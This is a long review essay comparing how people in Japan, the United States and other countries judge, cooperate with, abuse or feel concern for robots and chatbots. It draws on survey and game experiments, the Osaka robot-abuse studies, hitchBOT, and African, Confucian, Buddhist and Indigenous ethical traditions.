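Their first experiment included 270 people from 27 countries, but only two participants were from Japan. Animism influenced all three tendencies, which in turn influenced how much thought, emotion and intention people saw in robots. Unlike Ikari and colleagues, the researchers measured animism by asking about spirits in nature, such as those in the sea and mountains. In their second experiment, they compared Western and East Asian participants. Western participants' views of a robot's mind depended more on how human they considered it, while East Asian participants' views depended more on their readiness to explain its behaviour by mental states.

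If this is right, an American may need to see a robot as nearly human before crediting it with a mind, and some people find nearly human machines disturbing. Someone in Japan may credit a robot with a mind while still regarding it as a machine. Ikari and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why animism is associated with moral concern only in Japan. Spatola and colleagues' results make the explanation plausible but don't test it, because they concern the attribution of minds rather than moral concern, and "East Asian" covers several countries with different religious histories.

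### When robots do wrong

If people in Japan generally had a different moral relationship with robots, they might also judge robots differently as moral agents. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested this with a version of the trolley problem. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a train about to crash and kill four miners. The only way to save them is to divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot had decided and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

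The first experiment, with 503 people in Japan, relied on earlier American studies for comparison. For the second, the researchers collected data in both countries at the same time and analysed the answers of 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers. They also made the choice more gruesome, because saving the four miners now meant opening a chute through which another would fall to his death.

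In both countries, people blamed the robot about as much as the human for sacrificing one miner, but more than the human for doing nothing. In the second experiment, average blame for doing nothing was 23.7 for the robot and 14.3 for the human. This difference did not vary significantly between countries. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people everywhere can imagine why a person would hesitate to kill, and so forgive him, but find it harder to imagine why a robot would.

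In the second experiment, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgment, for example by writing that it was only following its program. Japanese participants were more willing to let the robot open the chute than to let the human do it (50.6% against 39.7%), while Americans made almost no distinction. The Japanese also gave less blame overall than the Americans, to both humans and robots. Blame and acceptability are different judgments, but this is some evidence against the idea that Japanese respondents judge all bad behaviour more harshly.

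In the side question most relevant to moral concern, Komatsu and colleagues asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, that robots can feel fear, pain and joy. The average was 3.45 in Japan and 2.17 in the United States. The published test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.6, close to the gap in moral concern. Both averages are low, though, and most participants evidently doubted that robots feel much. The samples also differed considerably, since the Japanese participants were students, mostly men, with an average age of 21, while the American participants were 37 on average.

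The belief that robots have feelings could explain the gap in concern more simply than a belief in spirits, since it gives people an obvious reason not to hurt robots. But it did not explain the other national differences in the trolley experiment, and Komatsu and colleagues did not ask about mistreating robots. Ikari and colleagues asked whether the average robot has consciousness, but they counted the answers as part of the animism score. Their data are public, so someone could check how much of the gap in concern that question alone accounts for.

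Studies of children might show whether a cultural difference appears early. Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural moral judgments and emotions in preschoolers*, showed five-year-olds in Japan and Italy videos in which either a child or a robot stole something or refused to share. Children in neither country judged the robot significantly differently from the child. Italian children attributed fewer negative emotions to the wrongdoer than Japanese children did, whether it was a robot or a child, especially when it refused to share. This difference between the countries shrank when the children imagined doing the wrong themselves.

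Even without a Shinto upbringing, Italian children evidently hold a robot to the same rules as a child. But this doesn't show that they would comfort a robot that another child had hit, so these studies don't rule out a national difference in concern for robots as moral patients.

### The three predictions of the animist account

The largest sample, from Ikari and colleagues, does not support the prediction that people in Japan are more animistic. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.08, so any gap on the questions they used is probably tiny. People in Japan do seem readier to attribute a mind or soul to robots. They gave higher ratings for feelings in the trolley experiment and for souls in the earlier study by Castelo and Sarvary. These results fit poorly with an explanation based on general animism, which would also cover things like mountains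 and old tools, because they suggest that the difference is specific to robots. In other surveys, however, Japanese students were more likely than students in Western countries to say that lifeless things have a soul.

The evidence is better for the prediction that, within a country, more animistic people care more about robots, although this held in Japan and not in the United States. The association in Japan was modest, at 0.19 after adjustment for other traits. Even before adjustment, animism accounted for only about 6% of the variation in concern among the Japanese respondents, and some of that may come from overlap between the questions.

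The prediction that the difference in animism accounts for the national gap does worst. With the stronger Japanese link, animism explains

0.02 × 0.19 ≈ 0.004

of a gap of 0.52, or less than 1%. To explain all of it, the average Japanese respondent would have to be nearly three standard deviations more animistic than the average American. A defender could object that the researchers removed the questions about Shinto, on which the Japanese might have scored much higher. But even if the Japanese had led by a full standard deviation on a score that included them, animism would explain only about a third of the gap at the same rate.

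The animist account could still be right if people in both countries are equally animistic but only Japanese culture connects animism with the treatment of robots. The published figures fit this revised account to some extent. They imply a national gap of about 0.75 among people one standard deviation above the average in animism, and about 0.3 among people one standard deviation below it. The gap of 0.3 is hard to explain with any version of the account, because it is between Japanese people and Americans who see equally little life in things.

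## How people in different countries treat robots and artificial agents

People may treat robots worse than their survey answers suggest. Telling a researcher that hitting a robot is wrong takes no sacrifice, but treating one well may mean giving up money, waiting while it passes, or refusing to join in when friends mistreat it for fun. In the experiment by Keijsers and colleagues, for instance, telling people that a robot had a mind changed their opinion of abuse but did not stop them from humiliating the robot.

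Respect for objects in Japan may be an unspoken habit that questionnaires miss. The best direct comparison of Japan with the United States had people play games against software for small sums of money. The evidence on physical abuse of robots is much weaker because it comes from single-country studies and a few famous incidents.

### Two games with a cooperative machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used two standard games from economics to compare how people in Japan and the United States treat a partner they can take advantage of.

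In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for himself with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100.

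The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test. He knows that his partner has already trusted him, so fear of being cheated can't be his reason for taking the extra 30 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that fear is a good reason not to cooperate.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports the American results, which come from nine experiments with 1,975 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Participants knew whether they were playing against another person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated about as often as people had in the same role. Participants expected it to be as cooperative as a human, but they were less likely to cooperate with it than with a person. The researchers call this "algorithm exploitation".

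Americans took advantage of the machine mainly when doing so earned them more, and did not seem to be motivated by a wish to beat it. In a third game, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner would finish ahead of the partner but earn less than by cooperating. In this game, 80% of participants cooperated with the AI and 86% with humans, not a significant difference.

The team recruited 600 participants through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing Japan, translated the instructions, and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same two games. The table shows how many participants cooperated.

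| Game and role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

As second players in the Trust game, Americans were less than half as likely to cooperate with an AI as with a human. In Japan the difference was only 10 percentage points. Participants in the two countries did not differ significantly in how they treated other people.

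### Whether exploitation is absent in Japan

Karpus and colleagues write in their abstract that the exploitation of cooperative machines is "absent in Japan", but their data support a weaker conclusion. To test the claim, they combined the second players in the Trust game with the people in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate. In this group, 69% of the Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with AI agents. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may still be real.

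The published confidence interval is wide. If people in Japan cooperated with humans 69% of the time, their true rate of cooperation with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about 48% to 73%. The researchers calculate that they had a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. By a standard formula, they would have needed roughly 550 people facing each type of partner for an 80% chance, and they had a little over 100. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines, though possibly less than Americans do.

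The evidence that the countries differ is stronger. For the same combined group of Americans, cooperation rates calculated from the published counts were about 73% with humans and 42% with AI. This gap is nearly four times as large as the Japanese one, and the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008).

Most of this evidence comes from the Trust game, where more than two thirds of the difference between the countries came from how participants treated the AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference was not significant. Japanese participants treated humans and the AI alike in that game partly because they cooperated with humans 8 percentage points less often than Americans did. They also cooperated with the AI 6 points more often.

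The Americans also played earlier, between February and May 2019, while the Japanese played between June and August 2021, during the pandemic. When the team repeated two games in the United States in 2020, Americans still exploited the AI in the Trust game. In the other game, they exploited it somewhat less and seemed more willing to cooperate in general. The delay might therefore have made the Japanese look a little kinder to machines, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in the Trust game.

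Recruitment could also have affected the results. Research the team cites suggests that Mechanical Turk workers favour one another, which may have raised American cooperation with human partners and made the treatment of the AI look worse by comparison. The Japanese participants were also older, averaging 45.5 years, compared with 35.4 across all nine American experiments. But the difference between the countries in the Trust game remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, religiosity and experience of economics.

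Translation may have had a small effect on the results. The English instructions said the AI was being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as humans are. The Japanese version used *ki ni suru*, an everyday expression for caring or worrying about something, which may suggest an agent with more of an inner life. However, some of the Americans in 2020 did not see this description and still exploited the AI in the Trust game, so the wording may not matter much. Leaving the description out in Japan as well could test this.

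LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release from the Munich university where Karpus works, states the finding more strongly, claiming that Americans and Europeans are significantly more likely than the Japanese to exploit robots. The comparison included no Europeans, although earlier research had found exploitation in Britain, and the participants played against software, not robots. Karpus also speculates in the press release that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. This assumes that people would treat a driverless car blocking their way as they treat a partner in a game worth a dollar or two.

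### Guilt about cheating a machine

Karpus and colleagues asked participants to rate six emotions after each game, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Among those who had exploited a cooperative partner, Americans reported an average guilt of 0.7 when the partner was an AI and 1.5 when it was a human. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human.

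The countries differ by about 1.2 standard deviations in guilt about exploiting an AI, more than twice the gap that Ikari and colleagues found in concern about mistreating robots. Guilt is also closer to moral concern than cooperation is, since people usually feel guilty when they think they have wronged someone.

Some of the difference could reflect a preference for moderate answers among Japanese participants. Their averages were closer to the midpoint of the scale than the American ones for all six emotions, including happiness (5.1 against 5.7). But they gave extreme answers as readily as Americans after games in which both players cooperated. The two groups also differed much more in guilt than in the other emotions. Answering habits therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the difference.

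A better test is whether the countries differ in how much guiltier people feel about exploiting a human than an AI, because a general tendency to report more guilt would largely cancel out. They did differ (*p* = 0.031), but the difference was no longer significant at the usual threshold after the researchers controlled for age, gender and other characteristics (*p* = 0.072).

The guilt was also moderate. Japanese participants who had cheated an AI reported much more happiness than guilt, and they kept the money. But only people who had exploited their partner answered these questions. If guilt deters people from cheating, the figures leave out those who would have felt the most guilt, and probably leave out more of them in Japan, because fewer people there cheated the AI.

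Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may feel worse because, as Komatsu and colleagues found, they are more inclined to believe that robots have feelings. They call this speculation and mention two alternatives, neither of which requires concern for the machine. People in Japan might worry more about their reputation even when their partner is a machine, or they might more readily imagine a person who gains or loses when the machine does. The researchers did not measure animism, but willingness to cooperate did not vary systematically with how religious people were.

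### Cooperation without moral concern

Exploiting a partner in a game is not cruelty. The second player in the Trust game takes points from a program that has no use for them, and he might see this as no worse than beating a computer at chess. Someone could exploit the program and still refuse to kick a robot dog. The reverse is also possible, since some people may keep agreements on principle, whoever or whatever the partner is.

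People outside Japan sometimes treat machines and humans alike in these games. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people in a Spanish laboratory played the Prisoner's Dilemma against other people or against an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human when they played only once, but in repeated games they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to exploit it when they expected it to cooperate.

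The Spanish result for single games resembles the Japanese one, although Spain has no Shinto tradition. If the researchers had tested only single games, they might have concluded that people in Spain don't exploit machines, but exploitation appeared when participants played several rounds. The Japanese participants played only once, so their results don't show whether people in Japan would also begin to exploit machines over several rounds.

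In groups, the label "AI" may matter even less. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot. Some groups believed the bot was human, and others knew it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers increased by half and divided equally.

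The label made no significant difference to contributions, and any true difference was probably no larger than about 4 tokens. People mostly followed their own previous choices and what the rest of the group had given. But they saw only the group's total, so they could not single out the bot. Anyone who wanted to cheat the bot would also have had to cheat two people, so this is weak evidence about how people treat machines when no other people are affected.

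When people face a machine alone, its behaviour can strongly affect how they treat it. In an experiment with 1,152 participants, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, let people exchange messages with AI agents before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. One type of agent was selfish, another always cooperated, and a third was "fair": it balanced its own interests against the common good and occasionally broke a promise. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, but about half a standard deviation less with the agents that always cooperated.

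Participants cooperated with the fair agents as much as with humans, even though they thought the agents had less capacity to feel, so moral concern does not easily explain their cooperation. They were more willing to take advantage of the most generous machines, perhaps because they expected to get away with it. People in Japan might likewise cooperate equally with humans and machines without believing they owe both the same treatment.

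These experiments also suggest that results from 2019 and 2021 may not apply to current systems. The AI in the Trust game made a single choice and could not talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let 126 people chat with the language model GPT-5.2 during repeated games. Cooperation with it was high and at first comparable to cooperation between humans. Conversation may reduce the difference that Karpus and colleagues found between Japan and the United States, or create new ones.

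### Children and a robot in Osaka

Physical abuse is closer to what an anti-cruelty rule would forbid. Some of the best-known research on it comes from Japan. Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent a robot called Robovie 2 through a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone blocked its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they did not, it went in the opposite direction.

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children deliberately blocked the robot, and some went on to hit, kick and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle. The abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were nearby. The researchers therefore programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse and move toward taller people or a more crowded area when the risk was high, which reduced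 the abuse.

Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues interviewed 23 of the children, aged five to nine. Most had behaved this way because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed doing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% called the robot "human-like" and 13% called it "machine-like". Half said they believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for the robot, though with so few children interviewed, the true share among such children could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

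Many of these children believed that the robot could suffer and abused it anyway. The belief may even have been part of the attraction, since a child who wants a reaction has little reason to hit something that cannot react. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Children who left it alone might have been even more likely to think that it could suffer, in which case the belief would still discourage abuse.

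The studies are evidence against the strongest version of the popular claim, that growing up in Japan teaches people to treat robots well. A milder version could still be true, because children may learn restraint later, as they do with animals, and children elsewhere might have treated Robovie worse. None of these studies tested the same robot in a shopping centre in another country.

In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) note that earlier attempts to make robots provoke pity had not worked well. In experiments in Japan, they tested three kinds of robot anger on children who were obstructing a robot. Only "furious anger", with a loud voice and vigorous gestures, reduced the obstruction. A robot that scolded children, saying that bullying may be fun for the bully but is almost always unpleasant for the victim, had no significant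 effect.

The scolding robot came closest to appealing to moral concern. Its failure might suggest that children respond more to being startled or told off, but some of the children may not have followed its argument. The researchers had deliberately made its language slightly too difficult for children so that the robot would seem intelligent.

Counts of abuse also depend on how researchers define it. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the definition that Nomura's team used, which covers frequently repeated verbal or behavioural offences against a robot's role or its human-like characteristics. Under this definition, persistently standing in the robot's way is abuse, even if nobody touches it. A study in another country that counted only kicks and punches would make the children there seem gentler than they were.

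### The journey of hitchBOT

A vandal in Philadelphia damaged the robot hitchBOT beyond repair two weeks after it set out from Massachusetts for San Francisco in July 2015 (DW, *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia*, 2015). Canadian researchers had built the child-sized robot to hitchhike. It could not move on its own and relied on strangers to pick it up and pass it along (The Independent, 2015). It had crossed Canada in 26 days in 2014 and had also travelled through Germany and the Netherlands.

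The destruction of hitchBOT in Philadelphia does not show that Americans in general are cruel to robots, since one unknown person or a small group was responsible. CBS News' *Life and times of the hitchhiking robot before brutal demise* reports that two men said they had taken the robot around Philadelphia and left it on a street in the old city at about three in the morning. By the next morning someone had removed its head and limbs. According to Fox Business' *Hitchhiking robot on cross-country trip in US meets its demise*, its creators did not know who had done it or why. Many other Americans had helped the robot on its way, and its destruction brought an outpouring of public support.

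The two journeys would not be surprising even if Canada and the United States were equally dangerous for robots. If hitchBOT had a 2% chance of being destroyed by a vandal on any given day in either country, it would have had a 59% chance of surviving 26 days in Canada and a 25% chance of being destroyed within two weeks in the United States. Since the trip ended when someone destroyed the robot, the last country was bound to have the worst record. If the researchers had started in Philadelphia, hitchBOT might never have reached Canada.

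The destruction of hitchBOT does not help explain a difference between Japan and "the West", because the robot never went to Japan and it travelled safely in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, which are also Western. Western ideas about human superiority do not by themselves explain its destruction, since the same ideas did not endanger it in those three countries.

A different choice of stories could make American children seem kinder to robots than Japanese children. IEEE Spectrum describes a demonstration by the American radio programme Radiolab, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a talking toy robot called Furby upside down. The children knew that Furby was a toy, but when it protested they worried that they were hurting it. In Osaka, children kicked the robot Robovie. The situations alone could explain this difference, because the American children were holding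 a small toy at an adult's request, while the children in Osaka were in groups and mostly unsupervised.

To compare countries, researchers would need to put the same robot in similar public places in many cities and record how many people encountered it and how many abused it. They would also need to match the time of day and the presence of adults. Even then, a low rate of abuse might reflect stricter supervision or greater fear of getting caught. Asking bystanders why they did or didn't intervene could help separate these explanations from concern for the robot.

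## Other traditions, other countries and the spread of chatbots

Most comparisons of attitudes to robots are between Japan and the United States or Western Europe, and most explanations contrast Shinto with Christianity. Philosophers have also drawn on African, Confucian, Buddhist and Indigenous traditions to ask what people owe to machines. Since chatbots became common, psychologists have also questioned people in countries that researchers had largely ignored, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Their findings don't fit a simple division between East and West, although few of these studies measured moral concern itself.

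### A person through other persons

*Ubuntu*, often translated as "humanness", is a central idea in sub-Saharan African philosophy. Philosophers in this tradition hold that people become persons through their relationships with others. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) applies the idea to two robots from recent novels. It uses "person" to mean a being with high moral standing, human or not. On many African accounts, human beings become persons gradually, by taking part in a community and treating others well, and some never do.

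Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* is about a solar-powered robot who keeps a sick girl company. Klara is loyal and kind, and the girl loves her, so Jecker and Atuire count her as a person. Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, can feel and reason, and he is more scrupulous than Miranda and Charlie, the couple he lives with. He reports Miranda to the authorities for lying in court to convict the man who raped her friend, and he gives away money the couple depend on. Charlie then smashes Adam's head with a hammer. Jecker and Atuire conclude that Adam was not a person, because he showed the couple no loyalty or mercy and never became part of the household.

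They contrast this with how two Western theories would probably judge the same robots:

| Theory | What makes a being a person | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu ethics | Taking part in a community and showing virtues such as kindness and loyalty | Yes | No |
| Kantian ethics | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Unclear | Yes |
| Utilitarian ethics | Sentience | Unclear | Yes |

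In Kitano's account of Japanese ethics, a robot's standing also depends on relationships, but the robot enters them through its owner. Jecker and Atuire consider how the robot itself behaves, so in their view a robot that helped its owner commit terrible crimes would not become a person, however close they were to each other.

Jecker and Atuire argue that Klara could be a person even if she feels nothing, which many philosophers would deny. In their view, sentience might add to personhood but isn't essential to it. They point out that in African relational thought, people have duties to their ancestors, who are not sentient, for as long as the ancestors remain connected to the community. A sceptic could reply that many people who honour their ancestors believe the dead can still be pleased or offended. If so, the example doesn't show that people can have duties to beings that aren't sentient.

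On cruelty, Jecker and Atuire's view of Adam is more relevant than their view of Klara. They draw on the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, for the idea that any being in a relationship with humans deserves some respect. On this view, people could reprogram, restrain or even destroy a dangerous robot, but Charlie was wrong to attack Adam in a rage. This would protect a robot that nobody likes, but not a robotic vacuum cleaner, which Jecker and Atuire consider a mere object even though some people are fond of their vacuum cleaners. They don't explain how much of a relationship a machine needs to count as more than an object.

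Jecker and Atuire still put humans first. They say that anyone who could save only Klara or the girl should save the girl, even if Klara related to people better than any human could. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because if moral standing depends on relating well to people, such a Klara should have more of it than the girl. They answer that humans can't avoid judging from a human standpoint, and that favouring one's own kind is acceptable if it doesn't involve cruelty to others.

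The African philosophers they cite are more openly human-centred. Kwasi Wiredu wrote that what is good in general is what promotes human interests, and Kwame Gyekye called human welfare the foundation of African ethics. This is in tension with the claim that anthropocentrism comes from Genesis and sets Western countries apart. Ikari and colleagues found more anthropocentrism in the United States than in Japan, but their comparison did not cover Ghana or Nigeria.

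### Rites, suffering and kinship

Philosophers who draw on Confucianism have proposed asking about rites instead of robot rights. A rite, or *li*, is a patterned act through which people show that they value one another. A handshake is an example, since two people perform it together without either forcing the other. On this view, what people owe one another depends on their roles in such shared activities.

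Defenders of this approach compare it to basketball. A guard who ignores an unmarked teammate under the basket has done something wrong, and everyone on the team can complain. But it would be odd for the teammate to say that the guard had violated her right to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly endangers a rescue robot fails in his role, even if the robot has no rights.

On this view, it may be fine for an engineer to kick a robot to test its balance, because the test serves a purpose they share. Kicking it for fun is wrong because it corrupts the engineer's character. Two identical kicks could therefore differ morally, and a survey question that mentions only "kicking a robot" would not capture the difference.

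Supporters of the Confucian view admit that current robots can't understand rites, but argue that something can have an elevated status without being conscious, as mountains do in Japan, and that people degrade themselves if they mistreat machines made in their own image. This argument locates the wrong mainly in what mistreatment does to the person responsible, so it falls short of moral concern for robots in the strict sense. The approach also works best among family members or teammates, and is less useful for encounters between strangers, such as those with the robot in the Osaka shopping complex and with hitchBOT by the roadside.

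Buddhists disagree about machines. For Mori, rocks and robots have buddha-nature just as people do. Other Buddhists limit moral concern to beings that can suffer, and older South Asian and Tibetan thinkers separated sentient beings from the "receptacle world" they live in. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, starts from the premise that all sentient beings want to be happy and avoid suffering. He uses it to argue for rules about how people should build and use AI, not how they should treat it.

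In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), Hongladarom explained that "machine enlightenment" was only a metaphor for perfectly good technology, and that he did not expect machines to become conscious soon. A writer in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle argues that Buddhist ethics concerns those who feel, because it aims to reduce suffering, and that AI systems do not feel.

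Kicking a robot shows disrespect for something with buddha-nature if Mori is right, but it wrongs nobody if the writer in Tricycle is right. Even then, a Buddhist might object to what the kick does to the kicker's mind. So we can't infer what people in a largely Buddhist country should think about robots from their religion alone, even if they follow it closely.

Indigenous writers from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota backgrounds have proposed treating AI systems as kin. Jecker and Atuire also mention Indigenous attitudes to the natural world as an example of moral thinking that doesn't require the things we value to be conscious. Treating AI systems as kin would involve more than accepting them, since people normally have duties to their relatives whether or not they like them.

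All these accounts are arguments about what people should think, not evidence of what most people in Ghana, China, Thailand or Hawaii do think. Jecker and Atuire caution that not all Africans hold the views they call African. Thailand shows how far practice can be from tradition. About 95% of Thais are Buddhist, according to Hongladarom, but the leading principle in the government's AI ethics guideline is that AI should make the country more economically competitive.

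Someone could just as easily construct a robot-friendly "Western tradition". Albert Schweitzer taught reverence for all life, and the American conservationist Aldo Leopold valued whole communities of plants and animals, so neither made sentience a condition of moral standing. Jecker and Atuire also note that the Western philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that a robot's moral status depends on its relationships with people. But a survey researcher would not use these writers to predict how the average American feels about someone kicking a robot.

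### Sentience in six countries

*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, recruited through the online platform Toloka, about the mental capacities and moral standing of various entities. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most closely related to the sentience they saw in it, meaning the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Agency, the capacity to get around in the world and manage social relationships, was less closely related to moral standing.

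Jecker and Atuire draw on ubuntu ethics to argue that a being can be a person without sentience, but perceived sentience was the best predictor of moral standing in Nigeria, as it was in Italy. The argument and the result don't strictly conflict, because relationships might matter to Nigerians as well, and a study that compares mental capacities with one another can't rule that out. The Nigerian participants, who work on an online platform, may also be less traditional than their neighbours. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that Nigerians don't care whether a robot can feel.

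The researchers introduce their question with debates about abortion and eating meat, so it takes some extrapolation to apply the answer to machines. If it does apply, a simple model of concern for robots would be

concern = baseline + (weight given to sentience × sentience people see in robots)

Two countries could then differ because people in one of them see more feeling in robots, because they give feeling more weight, or because their baselines differ. The six-country result suggests that people in many places give sentience a lot of weight, though it could rank highest everywhere and still matter more in some countries than in others. This is a reason to examine whether differences in perceived feeling explain the differences between countries. Komatsu and colleagues' Japanese participants were readier than the Americans to say that robots can feel fear, pain and joy, which fits that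 explanation.

### Social chatbots in China and Japan

Social chatbots offer conversation and companionship rather than information. Psychologists at a Canadian university compared attitudes to them in two studies of 1,659 people in total. In the first, they asked 675 students at the university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent, how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger.

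Students of European and East Asian descent both preferred talking to a friend over a chatbot, but the preference was stronger among those of European descent (2.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.60). The students also read a friendly exchange of messages, after which one party reported feeling very connected to the other. Some students were told that the other party was a human, and others that it was a chatbot. Both groups approved less of the bond when it was with a chatbot, and the difference was again larger among students of European descent.

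The two groups did not differ significantly in animism, so animism can't explain these results. The students of East Asian descent were more inclined to anthropomorphize, but scores on the full anthropomorphism scale didn't explain the difference in expected enjoyment either. According to the researchers' figures, answers to a single question, on how much consciousness the average robot has, accounted for about 0.06 of the 0.55-point difference, or 11%. The researchers chose this question after seeing the data, so 11% may be an overestimate.

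For the second study, the psychologists recruited 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China, who all answered in their own languages. Researchers often group Japan and China together as "East Asia", but here the results differed:

| Attitude to chatbots, relative to attitude to people | China compared with the US | Japan compared with the US |
|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment of a conversation | More favourable | More favourable |
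| Approval of someone else's bond | More favourable | No significant difference |
| Unease about someone else's bond | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while the Americans preferred the stranger. The Chinese also approved of a bond with a chatbot about as much as a bond with a human. Japanese participants were less enthusiastic than the Chinese on both measures. They were also more unnerved than the Americans by the conversations they read, whether the other party was a chatbot or a human.

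In this study, people in both China and Japan were more animistic and more inclined to anthropomorphize technology than Americans, with the Chinese scoring highest. Ikari and colleagues, however, had found no difference in animism between Japan and the United States. Anthropomorphizing technology partly explained why the Chinese and Japanese expected to enjoy chatbots more than Americans did, even after the researchers controlled for animism and exposure to technology. But they did not manipulate anthropomorphism, and enjoying chatbots may lead people to see them as more human.

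Another, simpler explanation for China's enthusiasm could be that social chatbots are especially common there. The Chinese chatbot Xiaoice has had over 600 million registered users. If using chatbots makes people more comfortable with them, attitudes elsewhere could change quickly as chatbots spread.

The American participants came from Prolific and the others from Qualtrics, and samples from different panels can differ by almost half a standard deviation even within one country. The study reduces this problem by comparing each group's feelings about chatbots with its own feelings about people. About 10% of the Americans, 29% of the Japanese and 34% of the Chinese failed a question about who had taken part in the conversation, mostly because they mistook the human for a chatbot. The researchers excluded these people, but the main differences between countries remained when they were included.

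A larger limitation is that participants only imagined a conversation with a chatbot or read someone else's. The psychologists also asked about enjoyment, approval and unease, which concern acceptance, but not about whether it would be wrong to insult or delete a chatbot. Chinese participants might therefore look forward to talking to one and feel no obligation to it.

### One chatbot in ten countries

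For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. The participants chatted in their own languages for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers instructed GPT-4o not to claim to be human. Afterwards, participants rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

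The countries fell into two groups, with an average of 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The difference is about 0.57 standard deviations, close to the gap in moral concern for robots between Japan and the United States, although both of those countries are in the lower-scoring group here.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues grouped the countries after seeing their scores, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. Even if all ten countries had the same true average, sorting them this way would produce a gap of around 0.2 points by chance. The actual gap was 0.69 points, so chance can't explain most of it.

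The two groups differ more clearly in wealth than in religion or geography. The four countries with lower scores are all rich, and the other six are considerably poorer. The researchers did not test whether wealth matters, and it could be a proxy for many other things, such as how people use rating scales or who joins an online panel. They did test cultural distance from the United States and found that more distant countries tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten countries this could easily be chance.

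Age is an unlikely explanation. Ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell, so the older populations of Japan and Germany should have given slightly higher ratings than the young population of Nigeria. People who had used AI more did not rate the chatbot differently, which counts against familiarity as an explanation.

Japan and the United States could still differ somewhat. With 100 Japanese and 200 American participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.34 standard deviations. A smaller difference could explain why the Canadian psychologists found more anthropomorphism in Japan. The two teams also measured different things. People in Japan may think of technology in general as more humanlike but change their minds after a few minutes with a particular chatbot.

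### What people mean by a humanlike chatbot

When asked about traits that seem relevant to moral standing, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious and 78% as at least somewhat empathetic. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked them to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of morality and having a soul.

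Many of those who ticked "conscious" may therefore have meant something like "attentive". The researchers suggest that the survey questions prompt people to endorse such traits. The word "conscious" may also have meant slightly different things in the survey's nine languages.

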